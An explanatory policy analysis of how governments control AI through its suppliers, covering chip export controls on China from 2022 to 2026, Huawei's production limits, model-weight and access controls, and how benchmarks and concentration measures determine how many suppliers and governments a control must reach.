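# Controlling AI capabilities through their suppliers: how concentration helps governments and substitutes weaken them

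## Why the number of suppliers matters to a government

A supply-side control is a government measure that restricts who may make, release, sell or give access to a technology, rather than who may use it. Such controls appeal to governments because they have to reach only the suppliers, whereas a rule about use has to reach every user, including the many who live abroad, where the government has no authority. If there are only four suppliers, all in its own country, the government can impose the control by sending four letters. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in this way since October 2022, and in June 2026 it used the same body of law to stop the developer Anthropic from serving two of its models to foreigners without a licence.

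Artificial intelligence looks well suited to control through its suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, showing that the United States and China hold about ninety per cent of the compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) behind the leading systems, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. A few firms therefore supply the frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable at a given time, and two governments have authority over nearly all of those firms. Concentration means how few firms, and how few governments with authority over them, account for the supply of something.

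When supply is concentrated in a few companies, a government can easily order them to cut off a company or an army. But the customer will then look for a substitute, which is another product or supplier that lets it do the same task well enough for its purpose. If one exists, the control may do little more than cost the original supplier its sales.

### The layers of AI supply

An AI system reaches its user through five layers of supply, and a government can step in at any of them.

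The machines that factories use to make chips are at the bottom of the supply chain. The most advanced ones use EUV lithography, which prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. A government with authority over a company that makes these machines can forbid it to ship them to factories in a given country. The next level is the chips themselves, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run models. Governments usually control these by requiring a licence to sell chips above a certain level of performance.

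Operators install these chips by the thousand in data centres. A cluster of 100,000, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026, requires three to five billion dollars in capital and roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A government can cap how much computing power a country may import for such sites, or require firms that rent out compute to report their largest customers.

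The fourth layer is the model. For practical purposes, a trained model is a file of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A government can forbid a developer to publish that file or send it abroad. The United States came close to doing so in January 2025, when it issued a rule covering the weights of closed models, whose developers do not release the file. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps in which developers count training compute. The next administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

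The last layer is access. Most users send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and never have the model file themselves, so a government can tell the developer whom to turn away.

A government order works much better at some of these layers than at others. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than AI's other technical ingredients, data and algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can withhold physical chips from a buyer, and officials can count chips and measure what they do. A few firms also dominate several steps of production, including chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication. Governments can't control data, algorithms and trained models in the same way, because copying them costs almost nothing and leaves everyone else's copy intact. Sastry and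 colleagues claim only that compute is relatively easy to govern. They warn that some specialised models could be dangerous while needing little compute, and that controls give their targets a reason to evade them or to build a separate supply.

Older export controls fit the same pattern. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes international controls on physical hardware as reasonably effective when the controlled object is material and traceable. Encryption software was neither, and when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s and restricted its export, cryptographic knowledge still spread through academic papers and open-source code. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the US government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000.

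### Emergence and spread

What a control can achieve depends on whether the capability already exists. A capability emerges when it first appears anywhere, and spreads when others obtain it, whether they buy access, copy the weights or build their own model.

Withholding chips from a country can limit both the training and the use of AI models there. A developer who cannot assemble a large enough cluster cannot train the model that would have had a given capability, so the control can delay that capability in the targeted country, whether or not other countries already have it. Running a model for millions of users also takes chips, so a country short of them can serve fewer copies of the models it has built.

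A government order to withhold access to a finished model comes too late to stop the capability from emerging, and it blocks only one of the ways the capability can spread. It also does not slow other developers, who continue training their own models.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between frontier targets, where a government cares about the most advanced systems at any moment, and fixed-capability targets, where it cares about one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but reproducing a given level of performance quickly gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level roughly every eight months. If that rate holds, a result that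 takes 100,000 chips today would take 50,000 in eight months and 12,500 in two years, even without better chips.

Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI capabilities do become easier to build in this way, although real bombs have not. Toner therefore considers chip controls useless against somebody with eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit how many players can build the clusters that train frontier models. A government can expect at most to delay the spread of a fixed capability. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, which gives time to strengthen defences before the capability is everywhere.

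Hardware controls are the best tool for a government worried about a capability's emergence, such as a rival state reaching a military capability first. They become less effective every year against its spread, such as criminals getting a hacking tool.

### Closed and open-weight models

How far a model spreads also depends on how its developer releases it. Users reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner, so the developer can withdraw it. Anthropic did this for every customer in June 2026 because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones. Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights and run them on sufficient hardware, so nobody can recall the model after its release.

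In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once people in several countries have copies of such a model, an order to the developer doesn't affect them, and they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Controls on an open-weight model therefore need to come before publication, and only the developer's own government has real power to impose them then.

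*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that American export controls limit what hardware China can build but do nothing to stop Chinese open-weight models from competing around the world. Anyone who downloads a model as large as Kimi K3 still needs expensive data-centre equipment to run it, but that buyer may be in Brazil or Indonesia, where controls aimed at China don't apply.

Closed models can also be misused. In 2025, a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the case as evidence that determined users can abuse a closed model through ordinary commercial accounts. Unlike the developer of an open model, however, Anthropic could cut off the group's access by closing its accounts.

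### How a hub becomes a chokepoint

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of how governments use private firms to exert pressure. It begins with how economic networks take shape. Newcomers to a network tend to connect where most others already have, because a connection there is worth the most. Over time a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic, though nobody planned it, and they become hard to leave because everybody would have to leave together.

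Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messages tell banks to move money across borders. In 1977, some 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, it linked about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Its founders wanted to replace the telegram and the telex, but they also unintentionally gave governments a way to monitor international payments or shut a country out of them.

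Those who control a network's hubs can use them to watch others, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint is a stage of supply that everyone depends on and that one or a few suppliers control. The fewer the hubs, the easier it is for whoever controls them to block the whole network. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together to block it.

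A government with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub against other countries. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union could use it against others only when member states agreed unanimously on sanctions, partly because the EU had no counterpart to the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions. The United States had the legal power to collect information from the internet companies on its soil, and used it heavily, but had no institutions for making those companies cut other countries off. Some markets, such as international oil trading, have many sellers and no hub that a government could control.

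Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI and describe the June 2026 order as a chokepoint being closed. They concede that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, rather than a network. This difference matters more than they allow, because a hospital can swap one AI model for another without anyone's consent, whereas a bank cannot leave SWIFT by itself while the banks it deals with still use it. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*, note that services such as OpenRouter and Amazon's Bedrock already let customers change models through a single interface. The model layer is as concentrated as the theory requires, but its customers are much less locked in.

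### Dependence and the way out

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explains why the lock-in matters so much. Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. He accepted that both sides benefit from trade, but argued that they may not benefit equally, and that the side that would suffer more from a break is open to pressure. Its dependence gives the other side power only if it cannot easily do without the goods or get them from somebody else.

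In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) rebuild this idea with modern economic models. They define a choke point as an input for which the coercing country controls a dominant share and the target has trouble finding alternatives. They add that power can rise faster than market share, so a country that controls 95 per cent of an input has far more power than one that controls 85 per cent.

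One reason the number of suppliers matters is that outsiders need to replace only what the target buys, so a small increase in their market share can greatly weaken the coercing country's control. Suppose the target buys 10 of every 100 units the world produces. If the coercing country controls 95, outsiders make 5 and could supply at most half of what the target needs. If it controls 85, outsiders make 15 and could supply all of it. Real outsiders have other customers, so the change is more gradual in practice. Clayton and colleagues illustrate this mainly with finance, where they think an alternative provider with a tenth of the market would let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. They cite Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after 2014, and suffered less from the 2022 sanctions than the countries imposing them had hoped. The exact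 percentages should not be applied to chips or AI models.

Market share is almost useless for judging how well a government can control access to downloadable models. That depends on whether a good enough model exists outside the control, because an open-weight model with one per cent of today's users could serve all of them next month if they had the hardware. Chips are harder to replace, since a factory outside the control can sell only what it makes and a new factory takes years to build.

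Sim and colleagues judge a country's exposure by how concentrated supply is, how easily the country could substitute, what switching would cost and how long a replacement would take. Two of their cases show why concentration alone is a misleading measure. Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80 per cent of British cloud revenue, and fewer than one customer in a hundred switches provider in a year, so exposure there is high. Singapore depends on a similarly small group of foreign firms for frontier models, but Sim and colleagues rate its exposure as extreme only for chips and training. They rate it as moderate for the use of models, because businesses there can switch between suppliers or fall back on open models.

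Anyone judging a proposed control has to answer these questions in order, because each answer helps with the next. What should the control stop the target from doing, and at what level of performance? Who can supply that capability today, and which governments have authority over those suppliers? What could the target use instead? How long would the control delay the target? At which layer should the control apply? Which other governments would have to join? How will buyers and rivals try to get around it?

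## Chipmaking as the model case

Controls on advanced chips are the best benchmark for other supply-side controls on AI. Few firms make the chips, the machines that produce them, or the memory they use, and almost all of those firms are in the United States or countries allied to it. The United States has also restricted sales to China for four years, long enough to see what such controls achieve.

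### The suppliers at each stage

A company such as the American firm Nvidia designs an AI chip with specialised software. A factory then builds the chip up on a disc of silicon. Its machines deposit a thin film, print a circuit pattern on it with light, etch the pattern into place and repeat this cycle dozens of times. A packaging plant joins the finished pieces of silicon, called dies, to stacks of fast memory.

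Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* uses industry figures from about 2021 to show who supplies the main chipmaking inputs. Lin does not expect newer figures to differ much.

| Input | Main suppliers | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Most advanced older (DUV) lithography machines | ASML; Nikon (Japan) | 91%; 9% |
| Machines that coat wafers for lithography | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 96% |
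| Electrochemical coating tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US) | 100% |
| Tools that etch conducting layers | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US); Hitachi and Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 84%; 16% |
| Advanced photomasks (the stencils for circuit patterns) | Firms in Japan; the US; Taiwan | 53%; 40%; 7% |
| Chip-design software | US firms | 96% |

An ASML EUV machine is about the size of a bus and costs around $150 million. Most of the machines go to TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, the only three firms at the leading edge of fabrication. TSMC is well ahead of the other two. It makes chips that other companies design, and Nvidia depends on it for AI chips.

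High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52 per cent of the world's output in 2026.

Epoch AI expects the chip designer Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce 1.5 million. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips that a buyer could use instead of Nvidia's, but all three are American, so the US government can block those sales too.

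A high market share doesn't always make a chokepoint. Japan has 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, the machines that move silicon discs around a factory, but these are relatively simple, and several other countries, including China, already make them. American firms dominate design software, but software is easier to pass on than a machine the size of a bus, and Lin notes that China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries all design their own chips.

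### Why rivals take so long to appear

A leading-edge chip factory costs more than $20 billion, which is too much for most private firms but not for China's government, which has treated chips as a national priority for years. The harder obstacles take a long time to overcome even with ample funding.

Much of the skill in chipmaking is tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire by running a process for years and cannot fully write down. An EUV machine fires lasers at droplets of tin to produce its light, and less than one per cent of the energy leaving the light source reaches the silicon. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), many in the industry, including Intel, doubted that EUV would ever be viable.

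The same paper compares two of Huawei's attempts to replace American software. When the United States cut Huawei off from Google's Android in 2019, the company built its own phone operating system on open-source software. It has no similar starting point for chip design software, so it has to write its own algorithms for laying out circuits. It also needs models of how each manufacturing process behaves, which existing suppliers have refined over decades.

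A newcomer also has to replace the suppliers' own suppliers. An EUV machine contains many thousands of specialised parts, and some have only one source, such as the mirrors made by the German firm Carl Zeiss. Someone who stole the plans for an EUV machine would still have to learn to make those mirrors, whereas stolen model weights can be run the same day.

China has found ways to do without the best machines. In 2022 its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, produced 7-nanometre chips using older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. (The nanometre figure names a generation of technology and is not a measurement.) SMIC splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another, a method known as multi-patterning. Each extra exposure takes time, adds cost and creates another chance of error.

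CSIS reported that Huawei was testing an EUV prototype and aimed to produce 5-nanometre chips with it by 2026. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI expects Chinese EUV machines to arrive after 2030 and SMIC to remain at roughly the 5-nanometre level until then.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used in Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects both companies to improve and TSMC to keep roughly a twofold lead until the end of the decade.

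### The controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for sales to China of AI chips above a set level of performance, and of the equipment and services that Chinese factories would need to make their own. The rules also covered certain chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. Hardly any advanced factory can operate without such tools and software, so the rules applied to TSMC as well as Nvidia.

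The first performance limit depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the altered chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department extended the limits to cover those chips in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the new limit.

CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, including 2.69 million that Nvidia had altered for the Chinese market. More than half of China's stock would therefore have come from legal American exports. The projection was probably too high, because it assumed large deliveries of the H20. Washington began to require licences for that chip as well in April 2025, and Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold none in China in the following quarter. Still, a performance limit leaves chips just below it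 on sale, and a buyer can make up for some of the lower performance by buying more of them.

The equipment controls depended on other governments, since ASML is Dutch and Nikon is Japanese. The Netherlands had never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted the most advanced DUV machines, but by then SMIC owned some.

The United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls in December 2024. Before the restriction took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks, which Epoch AI estimates is enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

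In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the widest rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chip sales to most of the world. It also contained the short-lived control on model weights. That spring, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and then began to relax the controls on China as well.

After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. Licensing policy changed in January 2026, when the US government began to review applications one by one, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government also put a 25 per cent tariff on the chips. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the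 export-control bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips and related products from the H200 family in the three months to 25 October 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. If all the revenue had come from H200s at an assumed price of about $30,000 each, Nvidia would have sold 80,000 of them. Three months of licensed sales would then have added about as much computing power as China has in one of its largest AI data centres.

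The most recent change, on 16 November 2026, tightened the controls again. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) describes a rule aimed at Chinese companies that train their models on chips in other countries' data centres. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need an American licence to buy advanced AI chips. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt. The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, about a year and a half after the government stopped defending it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the new licences.

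### What China can make for itself

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's. The result doesn't account for memory or software, so it measures only theoretical performance.

By this measure, Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 production at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each has six to seven times the computing power. Huawei's total is less than four per cent of Nvidia's, and only six per cent at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the H100's arithmetic speed, which puts it some four years behind Nvidia.

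Much of Huawei's earlier production used foreign parts. Investigators who took apart its main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled some of these parts and smuggled in others. It depends much more on SMIC for the Ascend 950, and has shrunk the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each.

Epoch AI thinks manufacturing defects are the likely reason for the smaller dies. If defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the share of dies of area *A* without defects is about e^(−DA). With an illustrative *D* of 0.2, 26 per cent of the larger dies would work, compared with 45 per cent of the smaller ones. A less mature factory has a higher *D* and loses most on the large dies that powerful AI chips need.

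Memory is a tighter limit at present. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But China cannot make nearly enough HBM to go with them. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 use HBM from the old stockpile or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

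Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei. By 2028, growth in Chinese memory production would reduce Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte would rise to nine times because its chips are improving faster. Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing power.

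These forecasts rest on estimates about Chinese factories that few outsiders can inspect. Epoch AI also tested assumptions much more favourable to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provided, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory production grew eighteenfold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, Huawei's output in 2030 would still be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

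Huawei can make up for part of the difference by connecting more chips. It plans to sell systems that link 8,192 of them, whereas a standard Nvidia rack links 72. These large systems suit some work well, but data has to pass through several layers of shared connections to reach a distant chip. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows the systems down.

Its software is also weaker. Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. But the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips are already good enough for large training runs, and the main problem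 is how few there are.

The shortage can be seen in satellite images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, looked for moving fans and water vapour to see which were running, and used Huawei's past sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

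Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has about 113,000 Ascend chips, equal to 81,000 H100s. That is around seven per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their margin of error runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly three to twelve per cent of Colossus 2. They searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to between five and six per cent.

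China has the buildings and electricity for data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. That is over 40 per cent of the American total, but China's AI computing power is a far smaller fraction of America's, as one would expect if China is short of chips.

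The shortage also affects foreign buyers. Huawei had planned to sell its AI chips around the world but put the plan aside in September, according to Shilov (2026), *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. For now, a country that Washington refuses to supply cannot simply order from Huawei instead.

The controls caused only part of this gap. Nvidia and TSMC were far ahead of their Chinese competitors in 2022 and would probably still lead without any restrictions. The controls' effect is clearest where Chinese firms lost foreign parts they had been using, as with TSMC's dies and Korean memory. Whether the controls also pushed China to build its own industry sooner is a separate question.

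### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers can use more chips than Huawei produces, because they also obtain Nvidia chips illegally and rent them abroad. Neither quantity is well known. CSIS left smuggled chips out of its count because it could not quantify them, and it did not try to count rented ones.

Reuters reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department delayed its new rule. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and says some of the chips may have gone on to China.

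Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and equals about 2.5 H100s. If Megaspeed had spent the whole $12 billion on B300s, it would have bought roughly 300,000, or 750,000 H100-equivalents. The real number must be lower, since the price of a data-centre system covers more than its chips. Nobody has shown how many ended up in Chinese hands. Even so, one intermediary's orders could come close to Huawei's entire 2026 output, while amounting to about three per cent of Nvidia's.

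Leaks on this scale matter a great deal to a Chinese developer short of chips, but do much less to close the gap between the two countries. They also make chips harder to count. An export office can track shipments at a border, but the customer using a chip in a Malaysian data centre may be anywhere. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China is using the compute it has unless cloud companies are required to identify their customers.

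### A compute gap and capable models

People who think the controls worked point to these production figures. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that Huawei has virtually no chance of catching Nvidia, and that China's shortage will get worse as its demand grows. It calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

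CFR overstates the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. It says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave the company making less than half as much as Nvidia. Epoch AI's count implies that a hundredfold increase on this year's production would give Huawei 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Nobody expects such growth, so CFR's conclusion still holds.

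Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls are largely failing at what it takes to be their purpose, slowing Chinese AI. It notes that DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. DeepSeek did this by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data, so Chatham House concludes that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint.

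Chatham House cites DeepSeek, but the company trained its best-known early models on Nvidia H800s, the altered chips that Washington allowed China to buy until October 2023. Its success shows that skilled engineers can do a lot with somewhat inferior American hardware, but it is little evidence of what they could do without it. Chatham House also cites Huawei's 2023 phone, which contained an advanced processor made by SMIC. A phone processor is much smaller than an AI die, so a factory with a high defect rate can still make enough of them.

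Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources, and many supporters of the controls accept that Chinese models are good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) combined both views, predicting that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year and arguing that the United States would keep its real advantage of owning far more and better chips.

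One camp measures how much computing power China has, and the other measures how good its best models are. The two measures can diverge because training a single model takes only part of a country's chips. CSIS argues that national totals therefore matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips could in principle give them all to one developer, which would then have as many as each of the rival's developers if the rival split its chips equally among ten.

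CSIS believed China could already match xAI's 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis, and might keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. The first claim looks about right, since Horinger alone now has more than 100,000 chips, though weaker ones. The second seems to overestimate China, because Colossus 2 has already passed the equivalent of a million H100s, while Epoch AI expects Horinger to have only 141,000 in early 2028. CSIS thought pooling chips would stop working once a single model needed millions of them, which it expected by 2030.

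Even after the best model is finished, total computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run and how many AI agents can work at once. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A country that adds no chips therefore soon holds a small share of the total.

The production figures and the models' quality don't show how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, which suggests that they would otherwise have bought many more and done more with them. There is good evidence that the controls helped limit the scale of Chinese AI, but they did not keep China from building highly capable models.

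### What made the control strong

Six properties account for most of the strength of the chip controls:

- Very few firms hold each of several stages in a row. A buyer who gets around the limit on finished chips and tries to make its own then needs lithography machines, and after those it needs memory.
- The suppliers' governments are allies, and American rules also cover many products that foreign firms make with American tools.
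- Chips and chipmaking machines are physical goods that officials can count, though rented chips are harder to trace to a user.
- A new supplier needs a decade or more, because much of the necessary skill comes only from running the process, and the leaders improve in the meantime.
- The available substitute is worse in quality and also scarce. Huawei could make up for weaker chips with larger numbers if it had the memory to build them.
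- Buyers have to keep buying. China's stockpile of memory softened the 2024 restriction for about two years, but demand kept growing and the stockpile did not.

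## Defining the capability and counting who can supply it

Officials can define an advanced chip by setting a limit on its operations per second, then look up which companies sell faster chips. "Advanced AI" has no comparable definition. It could mean the three or four best models in the world, or every model that can write a passable computer program. A government has to decide which capabilities it wants to stop before it can know how many suppliers it has to restrict.

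On the loosest definition of the capability, there are far too many suppliers for governments to control. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists seven American companies with serious models of their own and counts dozens in China, including Alibaba, Tencent and the food-delivery company Meituan. Quite small models can also compete on some tasks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the university's AI institute, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

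### How the benchmark changes the count

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many test results into a single score for each model. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) shows that six developers had a model above 50 points in mid-July 2026: Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot AI (57), SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, 54), Z.ai (51) and Meta (51).

If a government had set its threshold at 59 points, two suppliers would have met it, both American. At 57 points there would have been three, including Moonshot, which is Chinese. At 51 there would have been six, two of them Chinese. The US government could therefore have controlled supply alone at 59 points, but would have needed Beijing's agreement at 57. The date mattered as much as the threshold, since only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached 51 points before June.

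A general score is also a poor guide to any particular ability. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers examined the cyber skills of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 in July. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The hardest goal was arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models achieved this on about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

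The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network. A full attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about twenty hours. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. The strongest closed models finished the attack in six or seven out of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 finished it once.

A policy paper could use "advanced cyber capability" to mean either writing a working exploit for a modern browser or breaking into a weakly defended company network. According to these results, only a few American developers can supply the first capability, while anyone with a copy of Kimi K3 and the hardware to run it can supply the second.

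A usable definition of a capability has to specify a task, a success rate and a budget. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that one full attempt at a similar simulated attack cost about £65. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* of them on average. At £65 per attempt, a break-in costs an average of £100 with a model that succeeds 65 per cent of the time and £650 with one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time. That difference would deter few criminals. It matters more against a closely monitored target, because failed attempts can alert the defenders, and the Centre found current models fairly easy to detect.

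The July results also have limits. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on the browser test. But unlike a general ranking, the results are specific enough to use for counting suppliers.

### Firms, market shares and governments

Once a government has a benchmark, it can measure concentration in three ways.

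The simplest is to count the firms that meet the benchmark. The count treats a giant and a newcomer alike, so economists often prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares of the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A monopolist scores 10,000 (100²), two equal firms score 5,000 and four score 2,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

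Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large American developers were using in December 2025, counting both owned and rented chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share | Share squared, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
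| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

If these five were the whole market, the HHI would be about 2,220, which is highly concentrated. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, but the HHI depends more on how the market is defined. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so these developers use only about 36 per cent of it. If thousands of small users shared the rest, the HHI would be about 285.

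The third measure is the number of governments that must agree to the control. This is the smallest number of governments that together have authority over every supplier good enough for the target's purpose. In the table the number is one, because all five developers are American.

Adding a Chinese developer with 300,000 H100-equivalents and a model that meets the benchmark raises the number of firms from five to six. The HHI falls only to about 2,040, which an antitrust lawyer would still call highly concentrated. But the number of governments doubles, and if Beijing refuses to take part, customers whom the American firms turn away can go to the Chinese one.

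The number of governments matters most for a control because a government can compel the firms under its authority but can only bargain with other governments. Four equal firms in one country are easier to control than two equal firms in rival countries, even though the pair has fewer firms and a higher HHI (5,000, compared with 2,500). One government can order all four firms to stop on the same day, while the rival governments each have a reason to let their own firm sell whatever the other withholds.

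Some evidence from 2026 supports this. The June order went only to Anthropic, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading American developers have accepted the government's right to approve who may buy their most advanced systems. The US government has no such power over Moonshot.

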